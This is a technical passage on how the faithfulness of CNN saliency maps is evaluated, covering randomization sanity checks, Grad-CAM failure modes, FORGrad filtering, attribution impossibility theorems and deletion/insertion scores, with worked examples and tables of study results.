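A map that changes little when the top of a network is randomized may still be accurate, because much of the network's computation stays intact. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) randomized the upper part of VGG-16 and found that relevance maps still highlighted faces, hats and the outline of a fish, but not the surface of a lake. The trained lower layers responded little to the lake, so it could not have contributed much to the output, whatever the weights above them.

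Strong activations also tend to remain important. Suppose one activation is ten times another and both get random weights from the same normal distribution. The weaker one then makes the larger contribution in absolute value only about 6% of the time. Binder and colleagues prove a general version of this for groups of activations. The advantage disappears if there are enough weak activations. For example, a hundred activations of 1 together have an even chance of outweighing a single activation of 10.

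Randomizing one convolutional layer near the end of a ResNet-34 left its class scores clearly correlated with the old ones, because much of the signal bypassed the altered layer through shortcut connections. The relevance map also barely changed, as an accurate explanation should when the network still gives similar outputs.

The similarity measure also favors noisy maps, because a map of fresh random noise has no correlation with the previous one and so gets an excellent score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may account for part of their success in the test. Binder and colleagues ran a different test in which they blurred the most highlighted patches first. Guided backpropagation and several relevance rules did substantially better in it than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. They conclude that randomization can show whether a map depends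 on the weights, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the test. Their first version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image before comparing, and randomizes the layers from the bottom up. These changes made the gradient's maps look much more alike before and after randomization, but barely affected those from guided backpropagation and the z⁺ rule. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so noise evidently explains some of the gap but not most of it.

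Their second version avoids comparing the maps directly. It measures each map's entropy $\xi$, which is high when the map's values are spread evenly over their range, and computes the relative increase after randomizing the whole network:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ the new one. By this measure, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient, reversing the original order. However, the entropy is computed from a histogram of the map's values, so it does not depend on their positions. If randomization moved all the relevance from a dog to the grass without changing the values, the score would be zero. Hedström and colleagues also rated the reliability of the original test and both new ones on a scale where 1 is perfect, and all three scored between 0.52 and 0.74. Every explanation method they tested produced somewhat different maps when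 the weights changed, so all of them passed the yes-or-no version of the test.

The test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The failure of guided backpropagation in 2018 therefore does not extend to every task, but it is still a good reason not to trust one of its maps without a further check.

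### Ten kinds of class activation map

*SVD-Fusion CAM* used cascading randomization to test ten kinds of heatmap on 60 brain scans, with an EfficientNet that recognizes tumors. It reports the absolute rank correlation between each map made after randomization and the original map, averaged over five random draws of the weights.

| Method | Only the classifier random | Random down to a middle block | Random down to a shallow block |
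|---|---|---|---|
| PCG-CAM | 0.244 | 0.315 | 0.309 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 | 0.304 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, several layers | 0.280 | 0.264 | 0.362 |
| SVD-Fusion CAM, one layer | 0.307 | 0.348 | 0.347 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 | 0.302 |
| SVD-Grad-CAM | 0.331 | 0.260 | 0.302 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 | 0.275 | 0.285 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 | 0.364 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 | 0.575 |
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.387 |

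Eigen-CAM's first figure follows from its definition. It uses only activations, and randomizing the classifier doesn't alter any activation below it.

LayerCAM's map differs from HiResCAM's only in leaving out the negative gradients, and this appears to raise the correlation from 0.265 to 0.920. The likely reason, similar to the rank-one argument, is that without negative weights every random classifier produces a positive mixture of the same feature maps, and such mixtures look alike. This is further evidence against clipping negative gradients when tracing. HiResCAM's map is the sum of gAP's contribution maps for a class score, so its low correlation also supports the first split of a gAP tree, though the evidence comes from a different kind of network.

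In the deeper stages, the lower figures varied more between random draws than between most of the methods, so the researchers don't use them to rank the methods. A correlation of 0.3 also doesn't mean that a large part of the map survived, because even unrelated maps have an average absolute correlation above zero. For two unrelated maps with 64 independent values, the size of this network's last grid, the average would be about 0.10. Smooth maps would score higher because their neighboring values are similar.

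### gAP's own result

Cheng and colleagues ran both randomization tests on ResNet-18 in *Deeply Explain CNN via Hierarchical Decomposition*. To get a map they could compare with those from other methods, they continued the decomposition to the pixels and added up the gradients from all the splits. Rank correlations with the original maps were low, both after cascading randomization and after training on shuffled labels.

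This shows that the summed gradients depend on the weights and the labels, which is not surprising, since plain gradients had already passed. The summed map contains no filter rankings or contribution maps, so the result doesn't directly test the selected filters and links that make up a tree. Rank correlation also favors noisy maps. The main examples of gAP trees come from VGG-16, which has no shortcut connections.

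The tree's pictures have a weaker basis than its numbers. Cheng and colleagues produce them with guided backpropagation to show what drove each filter's peak activation. The method isn't used to choose the filters, so its failure doesn't affect the ranking, but it does affect names based on the pictures, such as "eye" or "nose".

Adebayo and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi's finding that some backpropagation methods distinguish poorly between neurons. One can check a given tree for this problem by making the same kind of picture for several other filters that fire at the same position. If all the pictures show a sharp eye, they show what is in that part of the photograph and provide little information about the individual filters.

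### Testing a contribution tree

Testing a tree requires deciding beforehand which parts should change. The split of a filter's response doesn't depend on any layer above that filter. Randomizing VGG-16's fully connected layers should therefore change the ranking of conv5-3 filters for the class score, but if filter 277 responds at a given position, its split over conv4-3 must stay exactly the same. A program that treats this unchanged split as insensitivity to the weights would reject a correct method.

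| Layers with random weights | Split of the class score over conv5-3 | Split of filter 277's response over conv4-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected layers | Should change | Must stay the same |
| Those and conv5-1 to conv5-3 | Should change | Should change |
| All layers | Should change | Should change |

The test itself could go as follows:

1. Build the tree on the trained network, and save the contributions of all the filters at each split, not only the top three.
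2. Randomize the layers in stages. At each stage, recompute the old splits with the same target filters and positions, using values before the ReLU in case a target is now inactive.
3. Build a new tree as well, letting it choose its own filters and positions.
4. For each old split, compare the signed contributions by rank correlation, and count how many of the top filters remain.
5. Compare the contribution maps of the same filters, also with their signs.
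6. Repeat with at least five random draws and many images.

Filters that are inactive on the image can inflate the correlation, because their contributions are zero before randomization and stay zero if only layers above them are randomized. If half of a layer's filters are inactive, ranking by absolute contribution gives a correlation of about 0.86 even if the order of the active ones is random. Leaving out the inactive filters removes this effect.

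Strong activations can keep some filters near the top of the ranking even after the weights are randomized. To measure this effect, one can keep the activations, replace the gradients with random numbers of similar size, and recompute the ranking. If the randomized network's ranking is no closer to the original than this random-gradient ranking is, the activations alone can explain the remaining similarity.

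The number of shared filters should also be compared with the number expected by chance in each layer. Two random sets of 16 filters share an average of 0.5 filters in conv5-3, which has 512 filters, but 4 in conv1-2, which has 64. The lower levels of two unrelated trees will therefore overlap more than the upper levels.

Shuffled labels are less suitable for testing filter rankings because they require training a second network. Filter 277 in one network generally doesn't correspond to filter 277 in the other, so the rankings would differ even if both networks had learned from correct labels. With shuffled labels, one can instead compare maps summed over all the filters in a layer, and train another network on the correct labels to see how much the maps differ between ordinary training runs.

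## Errors that gradient maps carry with them

A gradient map that depends on the trained weights, as the randomization tests require, can still show the evidence in the wrong place. Some of the errors described here affect only the pixel heatmap, while others can also change which filters a trace selects.

### Noise from pooling and strides

Gradients with respect to the pixels usually look speckled. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, traced much of the speckle to max-pooling. Max-pooling passes the gradient to only one position in each block, so large values alternate with zeros. Average pooling would give every position in the block an equal share.

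Strides have a similar effect. A 3 × 3 filter that moves two positions at a time covers some positions once and others two or four times. Neighboring positions therefore receive different amounts of gradient even if all the weights are equal.

Muzellec and colleagues measured how much of the gradient lies in high spatial frequencies, meaning variation from one pixel to the next. In VGG-16 and ResNet-50, this share jumped at every max-pooling layer. Untrained networks showed similar jumps, so training does not cause them. Replacing max-pooling with average pooling greatly reduced the jumps.

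The speckled gradient is still the correct derivative, so calling part of it noise needs some justification. The researchers removed its high frequencies and used the rest to predict how the output changes when the image changes. The predictions were nearly as accurate as those from the full gradient, and more accurate than those from a shuffled gradient.

Their remedy, FORGrad, applies a Fourier transform to the gradient, removes the frequencies above a cutoff and transforms the rest back. They chose the cutoff for each network and method on 1,280 ImageNet images and tested it on 1,280 others. The table gives the results for ResNet-50. The score is the insertion score minus the deletion score, both explained below, and higher is better.

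| Method | Original gradient | With FORGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies of the image) | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| VarGrad (variance of the gradient over noisy copies) | 0.36 | 0.35 |

RISE, which hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records the class probability, scored 0.41. It took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with about one second for the filtered plain gradient.

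The cutoff maximizes the score that the table reports, so some improvement was to be expected. On another measure, which correlates the map with the effect of removing random sets of pixels, FORGrad made almost no difference. But that measure favors scattered maps over smooth ones, even when both are random (0.31 versus 0.14).

FORGrad is a tool for pixel maps, and filtering the gradient would distort a trace between filters. In the earlier pooling block with activations of 3.0, 2.9, 1 and 0, the contribution of 3.0 matched the effect of removing the filter, whereas spreading the gradient evenly over the block would give only about 1.7. Grad-CAM already filters the gradient as heavily as possible, because it takes the spatial average, which keeps only the zero-frequency part.

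Pooling noise matters in a trace mainly when one chooses which peak position to follow. One can check whether a peak is an isolated spike by smoothing the contribution map after the multiplication. This leaves the filter's total unchanged, except for effects at the border.

### Class information in early layers

Averaging gradients over space can remove the difference between classes. Suppose a photograph shows a cat on the left and a dog on the right, and an early filter for vertical edges responds equally strongly to both. Edges on the cat raise the cat score, and edges on the dog lower it. The reverse is true for the dog score.

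| Target | Gradient on the left | Gradient on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat score | +1.0 | −0.8 | +0.1 |
| Dog score | −0.8 | +1.0 | +0.1 |

Grad-CAM gives the filter the same weight for "cat" and "dog", so the filter contributes the same edges, from both animals, to each heatmap. Multiplying the gradient by the activation at each position would instead give a positive value on one animal and a negative value on the other. Programs rescale heatmaps before displaying them, so viewers cannot tell that the filter's average gradient was small.

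The error is worst in early layers because their filters respond to details such as edges, which occur all over the image and affect the output differently depending on which object they belong to. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi et al., 2020) discusses this failure and explains why Grad-CAM works poorly outside the last convolutional layer.

Grad-CAM maps from successive layers fit this account. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data*, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) computed them for the four stages of a small network that recognizes hand signs. The first-stage map followed every contour in the picture, whether or not it belonged to the hand. The second began to separate the hand from the background, and the third had sharp peaks on individual fingers. However, each map explained only the predicted class, so measuring the loss of class information directly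 would require comparing maps for two classes on the same image.

Contributions from gAP avoid this error because they use the gradient at each position. A ranking of early filters by average gradient does not.

### Highlights in regions the network cannot use

Because Grad-CAM applies a single weight to each filter's whole feature map, it can also highlight a part of the image that has no effect on the score. Suppose a network's final layer does not use the lower half of the last feature maps. A filter is still applied across the whole image, so it activates in the lower half wherever its pattern occurs there.

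| | Upper 1 | Upper 2 | Lower 1 | Lower 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient × activation | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average gradient × activation | 0.75 | 0 | 2.25 | 1.5 |

Taimeskhanov and colleagues studied a trained network that ignores half of the image and found that Grad-CAM's highest value was in that half. They also derived this effect mathematically for Grad-CAM on a simple masked network before training. They report that most CAM methods can make the same error.

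The contributions from gAP avoid this error, but the picture can still mislead. Programs enlarge a 14 × 14 map and lay it over the photograph, so the pixels under a bright cell appear to have produced its value. But in VGG-16's conv5-3, an activation depends on a patch of 196 × 196 pixels, so the decisive pixels may be almost 100 pixels from the center of the bright cell. A gAP contribution map correctly identifies which neuron contributed, but finding the responsible pixels requires tracing further down to the image or testing with parts of it covered.

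### Small changes and constant shifts

In a ReLU network, the output changes gradually as the image changes, but the gradient can jump. Consider

$$f(x_1,x_2) = x_1 + 100\max(0,\,x_2 - 1)$$

at $x_1 = 5$. Raising $x_2$ from 0.999 to 1.001 raises the output only from 5 to 5.1. Yet gradient times input for $x_2$ goes from 0 to 100.1, because the ReLU has switched on. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in 2019 that one can exploit such jumps deliberately, changing an image slightly so that the map looks very different while the predicted class stays the same.

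Ordinary random noise also alters the maps, and how much depends on the network. Göller, Amjad and colleagues (2026), in *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability*, trained VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, on three subsets of ImageNet with 80 classes each. They saved ten versions of each trained network during training, giving 90 model states with accuracies from about 10% to 80%. Under small perturbations, Grad-CAM's maps changed most in VGG-16, less in ResNet-50 and least in ConvNeXt. In VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the maps became more sensitive as accuracy rose.

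Integrated gradients handles the example above well. With a baseline of zero, it gives $x_2$ a contribution of 0.1 after the ReLU switches on. But it is not generally more stable than the plain gradient. On ResNet-50, Muzellec and colleagues measured a sensitivity to noise of 0.72 for integrated gradients, against 0.67 for the plain gradient, 0.31 for Grad-CAM and 0.22 for SmoothGrad.

These jumps can also affect a trace between filters, since its contributions use the same gradients. When two filters nearly tie for third place, a jump can change which one the trace follows, and with it the whole branch. One can repeat the trace on several slightly noisy copies of the image and report how often each filter appears. A branch that appears in only half of the copies should not be shown as the main route in the tree.

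Adding a constant to every pixel causes a different problem, which Kindermans and colleagues described in 2017. Suppose a first-layer filter has a weight of 2 and a bias of 0, and the pixel value is 0.1. A second network receives every pixel with 1 added, and its filter has the same weight but a bias of −2, so both filters output 0.2. But gradient times input is 0.2 in the first network and 2.2 in the second. Integrated gradients also changes if the baseline stays at zero, but not if the same constant is added to the baseline.

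This problem affects only the last step to the pixels. Except at the borders, where convolutional layers usually pad the image with zeros, the two networks have the same activations and gradients in every hidden layer, so their filters make the same contributions.

Rescaling a filter inside the network also leaves gradient times activation unchanged. If one multiplies a filter's weights and bias by 10 and divides the next layer's weights for it by 10, the network still gives the same output. The filter's activation becomes ten times as large and its gradient a tenth as large, so their product stays the same. A ranking by activation or by gradient alone would change.

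### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* whether an attribution can show how a model would respond to a change in its input. For example, a user who has the contribution of one feature, such as a pixel, may want to know whether raising that feature slightly would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged.

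The theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions, one per feature, each feature's contribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, satisfy both.

The theorem also makes two assumptions about the model and its inputs:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around its present one, and the baseline includes values outside the neighborhood the user is asking about.
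- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions with any behavior of interest inside the neighborhood and simple piecewise linear behavior outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Suppose the user wants to tell two behaviors apart, such as rising and falling. Let the specificity be the chance of correctly recognizing the first behavior, and the sensitivity the chance of correctly recognizing the second, each for the least favorable model. Then any decision rule that uses only the attribution satisfies

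$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A rule that recognizes the second behavior 80% of the time can therefore recognize the first at most 20% of the time. Guessing without looking at the attribution gives the same trade-off.

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature. Completeness then forces the contribution to equal the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, all three of these functions give the feature a contribution of 1:

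| Function | Contribution | Effect of raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 | Effect of lowering $x$ from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | +0.1 | −1 |
| $3\max(0,x) - 4\max(0,x-0.5)$ | 1 | −0.1 | −1 |
| $2\max(0,x) - 2\max(0,x-0.5)$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Completeness fixes the total change from the baseline to the input, but not the slope at the input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any contribution and any local behavior, the model class contains a model that has both.

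A trained network is not necessarily the worst case, so the researchers also looked at average cases. For the functions $ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with a suitable baseline and $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the contribution has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time.

They then trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and compared the attributions with the effect of changing one feature by up to 10% of its range. On the three image datasets, every method was close to random guessing, including the plain gradient. On tabular data with few features, the gradient and other local methods were sometimes much better. The image result concerns single pixels, which usually matter very little on their own, so it is weak evidence about whole filters.

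The theorem can also apply inside a network, if the layers above the filters are treated as the model. Conductance is complete and linear, so a filter's positive conductance does not guarantee that a slightly stronger response would raise the score. The theorem does not cover gradient times activation, which is generally not complete in a network with biases. For a small enough change in a filter's response, the sign of the gradient alone shows whether the score will rise or fall.

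However, a trace is usually meant to show what would happen without the filter. If a method uses a single baseline, removing the filter means setting it to the baseline value, which lies outside the neighborhood in the theorem. In the table above, the contribution predicts the effect of this removal exactly for all three functions, but the prediction can be wrong when several filters do the same job.

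Bilodeau and colleagues note that attributions still work for linear models, that gradients still work for tiny changes, and that running the model repeatedly on changed inputs directly tests how its output depends on them. They estimate that detecting whether a model depends on a group of ten pixels with over 90% sensitivity takes about 20,000 runs, and the number grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Filter ablation needs far fewer runs because it tests one specified change, which takes one additional run for each filter or set of filters.

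*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once if the features are collinear, meaning that they carry much the same information. Here "complete" means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that contributions add up. The proof requires only that equally good models can rank the features differently. If one network recognizes dogs more by their ears and an equally accurate one more by their fur, no single ranking can describe both correctly. The theorem doesn't rule out an accurate ranking for one trained network, but it is a reason not to present that ranking as a fact about how dogs must be recognized.

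### Deletion and insertion scores

Researchers often test a heatmap by removing pixels in the order of their importance. Let $x_{-q}$ be the image after removing the highest-ranked fraction $q$ of its pixels, and let $x_{+q}$ be an empty or blurred image after adding that same fraction. If $P$ is the probability of the predicted class $c$, the two scores are

$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 P(c\mid x_{-q})\,dq, \qquad \text{insertion} = \int_0^1 P(c\mid x_{+q})\,dq$$

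A good ranking puts the decisive pixels first, so deleting pixels in that order lowers the probability quickly and gives a low deletion score. Restoring them in the same order gives a high insertion score. The scores mean little unless they are compared with those from a random order.

If the deletion and insertion tests fill missing pixels in the same way, deleting the top 30% of pixels gives the same picture as inserting the bottom 70%. The deletion score of a ranking then equals the insertion score of the reversed ranking, and random rankings should have the same average score on both tests. Møller and colleagues derive a version of this relation, but note that researchers typically use a different fill for each test.

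The main weakness of these scores is that the altered images look unlike anything in the training data. The probability may fall because the alteration removed evidence the network used, or because the black specks disrupted its processing. One could retrain the network on altered images before measuring, but the score would then describe a different network.

Scattered pixels can do more damage than a compact patch, which makes random order a surprisingly strong competitor on deletion. Muzellec and colleagues compared smooth random blobs with the same values scattered over the image:

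| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 |
| Random, scattered | 0.138 | 0.179 |
| Random, smooth | 0.205 | 0.187 |

Scattered random pixels did almost as well as the plain gradient on deletion, but the gradient was clearly better than both random maps on insertion. A smooth heatmap that scores worse than random pixels on deletion may therefore still mark some of the evidence. A fairer control would be an equally smooth map, such as the heatmap of another image.

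The choice of fill can also change which network's heatmaps score best. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested heatmaps for four networks that classify defects on semiconductor wafers. With zeros as the fill, a vision transformer explained by attention weights had the best (lowest) deletion score, 0.221, while a ResNet-18 explained by Grad-CAM scored 0.486. With a blurred fill, the transformer scored 0.693 and the ResNet 0.559, the best of the four. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a compact defect leaves enough of it for the network to recognize.

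### Why Grad-CAM sometimes does no better than random

Three studies from 2026 compared Grad-CAM with random order and got very different results. Two are the wafer and sign-language studies, and the third, *AgroVisNet* (Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah, 2026), tested a network that recognizes plant diseases. The figures in the last row cover both Grad-CAM and a variant, Grad-CAM++.

| Images and network | Deletion, Grad-CAM | Deletion, random | Insertion, Grad-CAM | Insertion, random |
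|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wafers, ResNet-18 | 0.486 | 0.498 | 0.531 | 0.492 |
| Wafers, DenseNet-121 | 0.544 | 0.508 | 0.501 | 0.494 |
| Hand signs, small network | 0.081 | 0.211 | 0.888 | 0.605 |
| Diseased plants, small network | 0.340–0.356 | 0.225 | 0.925–0.932 | 0.902 |

Grad-CAM clearly beat random order on hand signs and roughly matched it on wafers. On plants, it was slightly better than random order on insertion and clearly worse on deletion.

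The map's coarseness probably explains much of the wafer result. A standard ResNet-18 or DenseNet-121 shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 32, so a 64 × 64 wafer map yields a gradient map of only 2 × 2 cells, which can indicate little more than a quadrant. Jia and colleagues found that the ResNet's maps had nearly the same blob in the upper left for all nine classes and hardly correlated with the positions of the defects. The sign-language maps came from a finer 14 × 14 grid.

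The evidence on the wafers could be located, since RISE reached deletion scores of 0.091 and 0.130 on the same two networks. Its advantage is somewhat inflated because it builds its maps by hiding parts of the image, and the deletion test also hides parts of the image. The ranking reversed on a second dataset of 256 × 256 product photographs, where Grad-CAM scored 0.413 on a ResNet-18 and RISE scored 0.886. The finer grid may have helped Grad-CAM, but the task and the networks' training also differed.

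It also matters how widely the evidence is spread across the image. A hand covers a small part of the picture, so removing the highlighted area removes most of what identifies the sign. A diseased leaf fills much of the frame, and Mandal and colleagues suggest that deleting a compact area leaves enough of the diseased texture to identify the disease. Random deletion damages the texture everywhere, which gives it an advantage on such images.

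The fill may also account for some of the differences. The sign-language and plant studies both describe using a blurred baseline for the deletion and insertion tests. With the same fill, random order should score about the same on both tests, as it did on the wafers. But it scored 0.211 and 0.605 on hand signs, and 0.225 and 0.902 on plants. So the researchers probably used a different fill for each test, and one can't compare their scores directly with those from the wafers.

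Differences in the networks' accuracy are a less likely explanation. Göller and colleagues found no consistent relation between accuracy and Grad-CAM's faithfulness across their 90 model states. They measured faithfulness as the correlation between a map's values and the effect of removing pixels. Some faithfulness scores for CRAFT, a method that explains a decision through groups of activation patterns, did rise with accuracy in ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt. The study reports no random-order control, so it can't show whether Grad-CAM was better than chance at any stage.

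In the wafer study, stability did not indicate whether a map was faithful. DenseNet's Grad-CAM maps had the highest median stability of the four networks, but deleting pixels in the order given by the maps worked no better than deleting them at random. A map can be very stable without being faithful, for example if it highlights the same corner of every image.

A poor deletion score also does not show that the filter contributions behind a heatmap are wrong. A standard ResNet-18 ends in global average pooling and a single linear layer, as CAM requires, so the contributions of its last convolutional layer to the class score are exact even on a 2 × 2 grid. The heatmap may be too coarse to locate the defect even when the filters are ranked correctly. Testing that ranking requires removing filters rather than pixels.
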